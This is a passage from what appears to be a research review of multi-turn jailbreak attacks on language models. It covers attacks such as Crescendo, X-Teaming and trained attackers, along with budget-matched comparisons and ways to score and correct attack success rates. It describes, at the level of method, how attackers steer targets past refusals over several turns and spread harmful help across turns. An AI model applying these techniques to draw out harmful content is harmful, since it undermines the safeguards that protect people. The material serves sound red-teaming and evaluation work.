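Message generation accounted for most of the variation in success rate. Crescendo's generator was the best, and replacing it with any of the others substantially lowered the success rate. Better refinement and flow control helped moderately. X-Teaming had the next-best generator. Both generators write their messages during the conversation, and the benchmark's researchers suggest that being able to respond to the target may explain why they did better.

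This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of live writing from the effects of other features of the two generators. The researchers also had to simplify the attacks to make their parts interchangeable. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door could each plan only one sequence instead of several, and ActorBreaker could use only one actor, which may have put these three at a disadvantage. Because each stage kept the winner from the previous one, the experiment didn't test whether a weaker generator would do better with different refinement or flow control.

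The results carried over to other targets. CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo did better. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.5% for CrescendoX. Testing a model only with the generally stronger attack can therefore underestimate how vulnerable it is.

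Another experiment tested whether an attacker needs multiple strategies. Crescendo used the same strategy every time, with random sampling to vary its messages, while X-Teaming used a new strategy for each run. Both had X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, and each made up to 15 runs, retrying only the goals it hadn't yet achieved. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly but ended at about the same rate.

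The different strategies produced more varied opening messages, but much of that variety disappeared later. With Llama-3-70B as the target, the average similarity between first-turn messages from different runs was 0.784 for Crescendo and 0.756 for X-Teaming. Over all turns, the two averages were practically identical. The conversations may have become more alike because they all had the same goal.

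*SoK* found something similar when it tested the components of ActorAttack. Adding more starting points raised the success rate, with diminishing returns, but removing the step-by-step reasoning that led from one message to the next lowered it by much more. Each extra starting point also gives the attacker another chance to succeed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from variety. A team with limited time should probably write one good sequence of messages before it builds a large collection of strategies.

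### Human attackers

The best-known evidence for multi-turn attacks is still the study of human attackers by Li and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company. The human attackers had success rates above 70% over multiple turns, while automated single-turn attacks had single-digit rates. This difference reflects a change in both the attacker and the number of turns.

The human attackers tried to get each of four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Up to three people could work on a behaviour, each for at most 30 minutes and without seeing the others' attempts. They could send as many messages as they liked and choose between three temperature settings. Another person reviewed the apparent successes, and GPT-4o made a final check.

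On three of the defences, the humans beat a combination of six automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points, even though the combination counted as successful if any of the six attacks worked. On the fourth defence, CYGNET, the humans succeeded 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but the Scale AI researchers couldn't rerun those attacks under their own conditions and warn against comparing the figures directly.

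The extra turns probably helped. Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn, and some of the tactics depended on a series of innocent-looking messages. But the researchers didn't ask the same people to attack the same goals with single messages, so we don't know how many of these goals needed more than one turn.

The ranking of defences also changed. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than another defence, RR, but the humans broke CYGNET more often than RR. A developer who used only the automated results to choose between them could have picked the one that was easier for a person to break.

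Scale AI released the successful attacks as a dataset of 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, an average of about five per conversation. The company removed the targets' replies and some sensitive material. The dataset is a good source of tactics, but it contains no failed attacks, so it can't be used to calculate each tactic's success rate.

The researchers also estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. The results depend on who does the testing. Most of their red-teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released, so a team of beginners might find far fewer weaknesses.

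### Trained attackers and intent drift

Scripts cost little to run and can give every model the same test, so they are useful for checking whether a new version has got worse. But a script can't adjust when the target responds in a way the script's author didn't expect. Attacks such as Crescendo are more flexible because an ordinary language model runs the conversation from instructions. Researchers can also train a model specifically to attack.

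Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes all its messages before the target replies to any of them. The target still answers each message in turn, with its earlier answers kept in the history, so this is a multi-turn attack even though the attacker can't adapt. Writing the messages in advance makes training easier because the attacker doesn't have to learn how to respond to every possible reply.

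The attacker is trained in two stages. Models often refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first start the attacker's output with "1." to get it to write a list of messages. They then train it on the lists it produces. In the second stage, the attacker writes several plans for each goal, and a program runs them against a practice target. Another model scores the target's final reply, and training makes the attacker more likely to write plans like those that scored well.

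The scoring has to account for intent drift, in which a conversation moves away from its original goal. For example, a student may want the homework tutor to solve exercise 4, but the conversation ends with a full solution to a similar exercise from the textbook. A careless judge may count this as a success because the tutor didn't refuse, but the student still doesn't have the solution to exercise 4. A small detour can help an attack by making the target less cautious, but the attack fails if the conversation never returns to the original goal.

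*SEMA* discourages drift by rewarding the attacker according to

*R* = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail).

Each part is a number from 0 to 1. Alignment measures how well the final reply matches the original goal, risk measures how harmful it is, and detail measures how specific it is. A reply that scores 0.8 for both risk and detail earns 0.8 if its alignment is 1, but only 0.08 if its alignment is 0.1. The attacker gets a separate reward for formatting its messages correctly.

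When the researchers removed alignment from the attacker's reward, the average success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, although the targets refused less often. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The targets never refused, and none of the attacks succeeded.

An attack can look far more successful than it is when the conversation drifts from the original goal. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, ActorAttack avoided a refusal on 88.3% of the goals in AdvBench, but a language-model judge counted only 6.5% as successes. In one case, the goal was a tutorial on identity theft, but the conversation ended with a question about how a famous fraudster's methods had influenced modern security. A tester should therefore give the judge the original goal as well as the attacker's last message, because the target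 may answer that message fully without meeting the goal.

The trained attacker did much better than the others in the study. With one attempt per goal, its success rate on AdvBench averaged 80.1% across two small open models and GPT-4.1-mini. The next-best attack, a single-turn method, averaged 46.2%, and Crescendo averaged 39.9%. But the researchers trained the attacker on 80% of AdvBench, so its HarmBench results are better evidence of how it handles new goals. There it averaged 75.0%, compared with 55.1% for the single-turn method and 40.9% for Crescendo.

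The comparison with Crescendo still isn't entirely fair. The researchers generated Crescendo's messages in conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and reused them against the other models, where Crescendo therefore lost its main advantage, responding to the target. The results on GPT-4.1-mini are more informative. On HarmBench, the trained attacker succeeded 79.8% of the time and Crescendo 47.8%, so training probably helps.

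The gap between the trained attacker and Crescendo was smaller on harder targets. On gpt-oss-20b, each succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench goals when scored by the language-model judge, though the trained attacker was slightly ahead when scored by a different judge.

Feng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of turns during training. The attacker improved as the limit rose from one to seven, then got worse when it rose to ten. They suspect that their attacker, which had only three billion parameters, was too weak to plan ten good messages. Longer plans also contained more text, so the improvement up to seven may have come partly from the extra length. The best number of turns may depend as much on the attacker as on the target, and a low success rate in long conversations doesn't necessarily mean that the target resists long attacks well.

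## Separating the effect of conversation from the effect of extra tries

A multi-turn attack can succeed more often than a single prompt for two reasons. The earlier messages and replies may make the target more willing to answer, or the attacker may just have had more chances. The right fix depends on the cause. If the context is responsible, a developer should include long conversations in refusal training and have monitors read the full history. If the extra chances are responsible, limiting repeated requests from one account may do more good, and a single-prompt test with enough tries would find many of the same failures.

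### Two comparisons that favour context

Multi-turn attacks can succeed far more often than single-turn ones. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports an automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B that succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. The attacker model, Grok-3-mini, sends a disguised harmful request. If the target refuses, the attacker uses the refusal to write a follow-up in the same conversation. Reddy and colleagues credit the gain to gradual steering, and suggest that long exchanges weaken the target's defences.

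Both conditions used the same attacker and judge, but not the same number of queries. The attack stopped at its first success, so each conversation had up to five chances to succeed. If five independent tries each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵) with no help from context, slightly more than the 86% success rate of the conversations.

Context may still have helped. Goals differ in difficulty, so five separate tries would probably have achieved less than 88%. Sending five single prompts in fresh chats would have largely settled the question, but the study has no such control. The attacker also adjusted its temperature and instructions along the way, so its later messages may have been better than its first whether or not the target had access to the history.

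Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, compared conversations with single prompts on the same harmful goals. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages. They used ADV-LLM to write single prompts for the goals at each conversation length. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap was wider for longer conversations. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-message conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

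Each format got one attempt per goal, but a six-message attempt uses six queries. That probably matters less here than in *AutoAdv*, because a script doesn't change after a refusal. The difference in attackers is a bigger problem. Song and colleagues trained their own models to write the conversations, then retrained those models on the conversations that worked against several test models. The single prompts came from another attacker and didn't go through this selection. Picking the categories where single prompts scored lowest also exaggerates the gap, since some of those scores will have been low by chance.

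A smaller test in the same paper seems to avoid the selection problem. The trained models wrote conversations for 50 new goals, and the comparison was with the original single prompts for those goals:

| | Single prompt | 2–6 messages | 7–10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

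The shorter conversations gained 3 to 13 percentage points, far less than the headline figure. Making them longer helped a little on two models and hurt on the third. Even these gains may not come from context. Nobody had rewritten the single prompts to disguise them, so the comparison also reflects the trained models' skill at wording a request.

### Taking the extra tries away

*MT-JailBench* tested how much five multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. It then ran with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts.

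| | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, limited | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ActorBreaker** | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| **X-Teaming** | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| **Chain of Attack** | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| **Foot-in-the-Door** | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| **Crescendo** | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |

The attacks used different judges, so the table is more useful for comparing budgets than for ranking attacks. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half on both models. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming normally rely on restarts, which give the attacker another try without adding context.

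Crescendo's success rate changed little across four targets, with changes ranging from a fall of 3.2 percentage points to a rise of 5.0. That rise is only eight goals out of 159 and is probably chance, since a smaller budget shouldn't help an attacker. Crescendo depended less on the larger budget because the benchmark's version retries individual messages and doesn't start over.

Changing the budgets can also reverse a ranking. X-Teaming and Crescendo both used a five-point judge. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming led by 14 points with the original budgets but trailed by eight with the limited ones. A reader who saw only the original results could easily credit X-Teaming's planning for an advantage that came from its restarts.

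The experiment has no single-prompt condition, so it can't show whether Crescendo's 79.3% success rate came from the conversation, the ten chances to get an answer, or both.

Some evidence suggests that extra tries explain more when the attacker is unsophisticated. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues, who argue that conversations built on direct requests often do little better than resampling a single prompt. But extra turns probably can't explain everything, since Foot-in-the-Door far outperformed repeated requests in *SoK* with about as many turns.

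### Folding a conversation into one prompt

Another way to test the effect of conversation is to remove the target's replies and keep the attacker's messages. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with the 537 successful human conversations that Scale AI had released. They combined the attacker's messages from each conversation into one prompt, in order, and tried formatting them as a bulleted list, a numbered list and a short program. They also ran the original messages as a conversation.

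| | Conversation | One prompt, range across layouts | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline claim that single prompts beat conversations by up to 17.5 points relies on the last column, which gives the single prompt three chances and the conversation one. This time the extra tries favour the single prompt. With one layout at a time, the folded version did worse on Llama, better on Mistral, and better or worse on GPT-4o depending on the layout, but it kept most of the attack's success in every case.

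Two other differences could have favoured the folded prompts. The judge read only the last reply in a conversation, whereas the response to a folded prompt could contain answers to all the attacker's messages. People had also written the messages while attacking versions of Llama 3 8B, so in a conversation with another model, some messages may have referred to things that model never said.

The conversation also sometimes produced more harmful output, which the success rate does not show. On GPT-4o mini, the judge gave its maximum harm score to 31.7% of conversations, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of single prompts. Some tactics, such as asking the target to continue from its own refusal, appeared to need a real exchange. Folded attacks were also easier to filter. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, let through 66.1% of the conversations but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, perhaps because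 the attack was easier to recognise with all the messages in one place.

For many of these attacks, then, the content of the messages seems to matter more than the exchange. Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues' attack generally still worked when they put the whole conversation into one message. Ha and colleagues went further by removing the target's replies.

But the attackers needed the exchange to find that content. They could read each reply, abandon an approach that wasn't working and build on one that was. An attacker limited to single prompts might never have found it. A conversation can therefore be a good way to search for an attack, even if the resulting attack works without the conversation.

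Folded prompts are useful for checking whether a new version of a model has got worse. They also cut the average input from 2,732 tokens to 1,096. But they only test attacks that people have already found, so a model that resists all of them could still fail against someone who holds a new conversation with it.

### Which turns contribute

To test the role of context, He and colleagues removed one earlier turn at a time (a message and its reply) from a finished conversation, then had the target answer the attacker's unchanged last message again. They counted the deleted turn as critical if a successful attack now failed, and as redundant if it still worked.

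In successful attacks, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical and the rest were redundant. This is some of the more direct evidence that context matters, because removing a turn doesn't change the last message or give the attacker another try. In failed attacks, removing a turn usually made no difference, but 5.9% of the turns had apparently hindered the attack, since it succeeded without them.

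These percentages are only approximate, as the researchers acknowledge. If two turns set up the same fictional scenario and the attack needs only one of them, removing either makes no difference, so both count as redundant. A turn can also count as critical even if it did nothing to weaken refusal. For example, if the last message asks for more detail on a method from turn three, deleting turn three may make that request unclear, and the attack then fails because the reference is missing.

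The results are useful for training an attacker. Many earlier methods gave every message in a successful conversation the same reward, even if it contributed nothing. He and colleagues trained an attacker called TRACE, which gives a message more credit if removing it makes the final reply less harmful. This change raised the average success rate from 72.4% to 77.5% and slightly shortened the average conversation. In failed conversations, TRACE more heavily penalizes messages that strayed from the goal or were unusually harmful or harmless for that stage. Adding this penalty raised the average success rate to 81.6%.

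The effect of a refusal also depended on the target. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker who gets an early refusal from gpt-oss-20b may do better to start a new chat than to continue.

The same study compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks with roughly equal numbers of calls to the target. Each multi-turn attack had one attempt of at most five turns. The researchers adjusted the single-prompt methods to use about as many calls, so PAIR could try five versions of a prompt. The average success rates across three open models and three sets of goals were:

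| | Format | Average | On gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AutoDAN-Turbo** | Single prompt | 40.9% | 2.5–5.5% |
| **X-Teaming** | Multi-turn | 38.4% | 32.5–36.5% |
| **ActorAttack** | Multi-turn | 36.6% | 27.3–40.9% |
| **Crescendo** | Multi-turn | 28.7% | 7.3–10.7% |
| **PAIR** | Single prompt | 20.1% | 3.1–5.5% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers and reuses strategies for writing single prompts, had the highest average of these five methods. By these averages, conversation had no general advantage when the numbers of calls were similar. On gpt-oss-20b, however, ActorAttack and X-Teaming did far better than either single-prompt method, and extra calls can't easily explain the difference.

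However, AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR used Qwen2.5-7B to write their prompts, while the multi-turn attacks used GPT-4o, a stronger model, for at least the planning. This makes AutoDAN-Turbo's lead more impressive but the gap on gpt-oss-20b less convincing. The averages also depend on the judge. When GPT-4o scored the same attacks, ActorAttack averaged 41.2% and AutoDAN-Turbo 32.2%.

TRACE did much better than all of these, averaging 85% when the researchers trained a separate attacker for each target. It also had at most five turns per goal, but that limit doesn't count the calls it made in training. The published settings are 130 training steps with 32 conversations each, or 4,160 conversations. At about three calls per conversation, TRACE had queried each target roughly 13,000 times before the test began. A comparison with an untrained attacker should report those calls as well.

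### Ten messages against ten tries

Suppose a ten-message conversation succeeds 30% of the time and a single prompt succeeds 3.5% of the time. In ten independent tries of the single prompt, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30%, of the time. The conversation therefore has no advantage when both methods use ten queries, even though its success rate is more than eight times that of one prompt.

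Whether the conversation helps depends heavily on the success rate of a single prompt. If each single try had a 1% chance, ten would succeed about 10% of the time, and the conversation's 30% success rate would be 20 points higher. If each had a 5% chance, ten would succeed about 40% of the time, and the attacker would do better with separate tries. A test with one response to each of 50 goals is too small to distinguish these cases reliably, because each success changes the measured rate by 2 points.

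The calculation also assumes that every goal is equally difficult. When difficulty varies, ten tries succeed on fewer goals than calculated, so it is safer to run the tries than to rely on the calculation.

### A matched-budget test

To isolate the effect of the history, a tester can run the same attacker twice, once with the target able to see the earlier turns and once without. Adding the plain request gives three conditions, each with ten queries per goal:

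| | What the attacker does | What the target sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | Sends the unaltered request ten times | The request |
| **Fresh chats** | Reads each reply, then writes a new message | The latest message only |
| **Conversation** | Reads each reply, then writes a new message | The latest message and the full history |

The last two conditions should use the same attacker model with the same access to past replies. The attacker's prompt should state whether the target can see the history. Otherwise, in the fresh chats, the attacker may refer to earlier answers that aren't in the target's context, which would overstate the benefit of conversation. Retries, discarded drafts and side queries should all count toward the ten queries, and each condition should stop at its first success.

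The same judge should score every reply against the original goal. If it can count several replies from one conversation together as a success, it should be able to do the same with replies from separate chats, because an attacker can combine the pieces in either case.

Suppose the success rates are 12% for the plain request, 20% for fresh chats and 30% for the conversation. Rewriting the request in response to feedback would then add eight points, and letting the target see the history would add another ten. If fresh chats also reached 30%, the history would have added nothing. Each goal needs several runs in each condition, because one lucky reply could otherwise decide the result.

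The tester can also take the last message from each finished conversation, including the failures, and sample several replies with the full history and several without it. The new replies with the history are necessary because some attacks succeed by luck. For example, an attack that worked once might work only 60% of the time when the tester resamples the last reply with the history, and 10% of the time without it. The history then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, but counting the original success as 100% and comparing it with the 10% would give a difference of 90.

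This second test tends to overstate the effect of context, because the attacker wrote the last message for a target that could see the rest of the conversation. Adding a folded version, with all the attacker's messages in one prompt and none of the replies, shows how much of the effect comes from the attacker's own words. The judge should then read only the answer to the last message, so that answers to the earlier messages don't raise the folded version's score.

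Ten queries cost more in one conversation than in ten fresh chats. If each message is 100 tokens and each reply 400, the fresh chats use 1,000 input tokens, while a ten-turn conversation uses 23,500 because each new query includes all the earlier messages and replies. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do with a fixed sum of money should match the cost instead of the number of queries, which would allow many more single tries.

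Ten queries could also go into two conversations of five turns. Against a target like gpt-oss-20b, where attacks rarely recover from an early refusal, this may work better than one long conversation, so both are worth testing.

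## Scoring success

All of these comparisons depend on a person or a program recognising a successful attack. In a hijacking test, a program can usually do this by looking for the target string or the forbidden action. A jailbreak has no single correct output. Two dangerous replies to the same harmful request may have few words in common, and another reply may sound alarming but contain nothing usable. A person or a language model therefore has to read the reply and judge whether it is harmful, specific and relevant to what the attacker wanted.

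### What counts as a successful jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how well four companies' flagship models resist jailbreaks about weapons and cyberattacks. Five members of their red team labelled some of the responses by hand, using a written rule. A response counted only if it gave usable guidance on the attacker's original goal. Help with a different harmful task didn't count, however dangerous it was. For technical requests, the response also had to include enough detail for an expert to check. A reply that began with an apology could still count, while one that began by agreeing didn't count if it never gave the promised content.

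Their automated judge splits the rule into three scores from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini rates how fully the response complies, how relevant it is to the goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contains. The response must score at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the checklist, which deliberately lists more than any one response needs. Requiring all three is stricter than averaging them, which might pass a very harmful response that strayed from the goal.

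Neither the labellers nor the judge checked whether the harmful content was correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) did not require correctness either, and counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. This is reasonable for a test of refusal, since the model complied, but it means that the ASR measures how often a model complies better than how dangerous its answers are.

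Partial success is harder to classify. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers scored replies from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or higher as a success, which includes incomplete instructions with heavy caveats. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper on defending against multi-turn attacks, counts a success only when the judge gives the maximum score. If 20 of 100 replies score 5 and another 25 score 3 or 4, the ASR is 45% under the first rule and 20% under the second. If testers report how many replies got each score, readers can apply the threshold that suits their question.

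### One reply or the whole conversation

A target can also give its help in pieces, like the homework tutor that wrote out one line of the solution per turn. The three judges in *MT-JailBench* each read a single response, so they could miss this. Scale AI's testers score the whole conversation for this reason. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that attackers split a job into harmless-looking parts, and that supplying all the parts of a working tool amounts to supplying the tool.

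Scoring both the individual replies and the whole conversation is worthwhile. If the conversation counts as a success but no single reply does, the help was probably spread over several turns, and a person should read the transcript to confirm this. The tester should also check how much text the judge receives. Some judges process only the first 512 tokens of a response, which would cut off most of a long conversation.

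A third option, used by *D-Judge*, is to score every reply and count the attack as successful if any reply is scored as a success. This catches attacks that succeed partway through a conversation that then moves on, but each extra reply adds another chance of a false positive, as repeated tries at a single prompt do.

Some testers continue after the first success to see how much more harmful content the target will produce. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a separate success rate for each turn. When later questions build on a harmful answer, testers can ask them only if the first turn succeeded. Readers therefore need to know whether the second-turn rate is a share of all goals or only of those that succeeded on the first turn. If 60% of goals succeed on the first turn and 80% of those also succeed on the second, the second-turn rate is 48% of all goals.

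Some rubrics applied to whole conversations measure something other than attack success. The rubric in *TRACE* (2026) estimates whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, and it treats persistent rewording after refusals as strong evidence of that. This makes sense for a monitor, but if the rubric were used to measure ASR, it could give a high score to a conversation in which the target refused every time.

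### Scoring the request and the response separately

Scale AI's graders give each conversation two scores, one for the user's request and one for how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. They score the request before reading the response, because the response can change how malicious the request looks. To score the response, they consider what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

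The two scores together set the severity. If a model writes a working vulnerability scanner, the severity is medium when the user wanted to test their own code but critical when the user named a victim. A single yes-or-no verdict would not show this difference. Testers can also catch needless refusals, because they write about the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

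Scoring whether the attacker got what they wanted separately from whether the target should have refused is particularly useful when the tester's goal is hidden from the target. In a multi-turn attack, for example, the tester knows that a scanner is meant for a break-in, but the target may have seen only a plausible request from a developer.

### How judge errors change the result

Let α be the true success rate under the threat model's success criterion. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. When each goal gets one response, Chouldechova and colleagues give the average result as

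expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term is the successes that the judge finds, and the second is the failures it mistakes for successes.

They use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge's TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.38 + 0.08, or 46%. On the second, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. The first system looks 14 percentage points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. The judge's accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it counts missed successes and false alarms equally.

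False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If α is zero, the expected ASR equals the FPR, so a judge with an FPR of 2% would report an ASR of about 2% for a perfectly safe model. In September 2026, Scale AI ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts on six models. A language-model judge found violations on 44% of prompts for the worst model and under 1% for the best two. The judge's FPR on those two must therefore have been about 1% or lower, though it could have been higher on the others.

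Judges' error rates vary between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, an error that was rare with other models. The rates can also vary between attacks. Adversarial suffixes made of nonsense text may cause the target to produce strange output that a judge counts as harmful. Huang and colleagues found that their judge had flagged some responses that contained only special tokens, and they filtered those responses out.

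False positives can also change which attack looks best. Schwinn and colleagues had people check responses that an automated judge had flagged. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N, which can make thousands of tries, had the highest ASR before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If half of flagged responses are false positives and the errors are independent, four flagged responses would contain at least one real success about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a single response. Errors on the same goal probably aren't independent, so the true figure for four is likely lower.

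### Requiring three judges to agree

*MT-JailBench* compared the success rate from each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges all had to agree. The judges came from Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and the five-point scale that the other attacks use. These results are for the larger budget:

| | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
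| **Chain of Attack** | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| **X-Teaming** | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| **Foot-in-the-Door** | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| **Crescendo** | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| **ActorBreaker** | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door fell from nearly the best attack to easily the worst, and Crescendo rose from fourth to second, even though the attacks and the target stayed the same.

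The wording of a judge's instructions is a poor guide to how strict it will be. When the researchers applied one judge at a time to Foot-in-the-Door's conversations, Chain of Attack's judge reported less than half the success rate that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. This happened even though the instructions for Foot-in-the-Door's judge sound demanding, since they require harmful content with specific details that address the request and rule out replies that merely agree to help.

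Requiring agreement can also miss real successes, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. If three judges each detect 80% of successes and make independent mistakes, they will unanimously detect only about 51%. *MT-JailBench* has no human labels for these conversations, so we can't tell how much of Foot-in-the-Door's fall came from removing false positives and how much from missing real successes.

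The judges' mistakes are probably not independent either. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share its blind spots. Schwinn and colleagues tested four separate judge models and found that, for some harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

A tester may still prefer a strict judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a benchmark whose judge has a fairly low false positive rate. This may lower every attack's success rate, but the benchmark's designers considered it important not to mistake harmless responses for jailbreaks. That is a sensible choice for comparing attacks, but for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, missing a successful attack may be the worse error.

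### Scanners that depend on the evaluator

Vulnerability scanners run many kinds of attack and report an ASR for each, so a single scan may need several scoring rules. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring in Garak, which mostly looks for set words and patterns in responses. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and rescored the same responses with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two sets of scores differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

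To see which evaluator was right, they had GPT-5.2 judge the responses independently. These are some of the rates at which each evaluator matched it:

| | Garak's own check | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **PromptInject** | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| **Latent injection** | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| **Repeating memorised text** | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| **Writing malware** | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| **Supporting false claims** | 2.0% | 93.7% |
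| **All 22 unstable categories** | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The simple checks did reasonably well where success means producing a particular text, but very poorly where the evaluator has to understand the response. The PromptInject check was still wrong about a fifth of the time by this measure, so knowing the target string doesn't guarantee that string matching is reliable.

GPT-5.2 is also a language model, which may favour Grok-4.1. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, and 93% of the labels matched GPT-5.2's. In most of the disagreements, GPT-5.2 had labelled the response a success and the researcher had not.

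Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported ASR can be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. They base this margin on how often the two judges, Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2, disagreed. That makes it a worst case, because if each judge counts one success that the other doesn't, the two disagreements cancel out in the ASR.

Replacing only the few worst checks with a language model raised overall accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 checks replaced. Replacing all of them added $5.25 and made the results slightly worse.

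### Validating a judge

A judge that did well in one study may do badly in another. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to label harmful responses, on 596 responses from its own benchmark. It matched the majority of three human annotators 90.1% of the time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports 78.3% agreement on a different set of responses. In Schwinn and colleagues' data, the classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests.

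The last figure comes from an unusually hard sample. It contains only responses that another judge had already flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Ordinary refusals, which any judge can recognise, are mostly absent. *DoubtProbe* (2026) instead took 50 random responses from each type of attack and found that GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts 98.3% of the time. Agreement depends partly on how many easy cases the sample contains, so the tester should validate the judge on responses from the test itself.

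The human labels also need care. Timm and colleagues' labellers first scored the same ten examples, discussed their disagreements and refined the rule. They then labelled 600 responses, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reviewers then rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict. This raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 86% to 89%. But rechecking only disagreements can raise this figure but not lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases that the judge and the labeller both got wrong. The reviewers should also see a random selection of cases where the two agreed.

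Gao suggests attacking the judge as well. Putting a sentence of refusal before a harmful response changed between 39% and 88% of the correct verdicts from three language-model judges with at most about seven billion parameters each, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. Larger judges may be less susceptible, but the check is easy to run, and it matters for multi-turn tests because a target may apologise before it complies.

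### Correcting the estimate

People should label both the responses that the judge flagged as successes and those it rejected. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, so the reported attack success rate is 10%. People read all 100 and find that 90 are real successes. They also read 100 of the 900 rejected responses, chosen at random, and find ten successes that the judge missed. That suggests about 90 missed successes among the 900, so the true rate is about 18%. With only 100 rejected responses checked, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 25%.

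Pooling the 200 labels would give the wrong error rates. The judge found 90 of the 100 successes in the pool, a TPR of 90%, but only about half of the 180 successes in the full set. The rates Timm and colleagues published, an FPR of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%, may be misleading for the same reason. They chose two-thirds of their sample so that the judge had flagged about half of that part, a share unlikely to match the full test.

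Once the error rates are right for the full test, the tester can rearrange Chouldechova and colleagues' formula to estimate the true success rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

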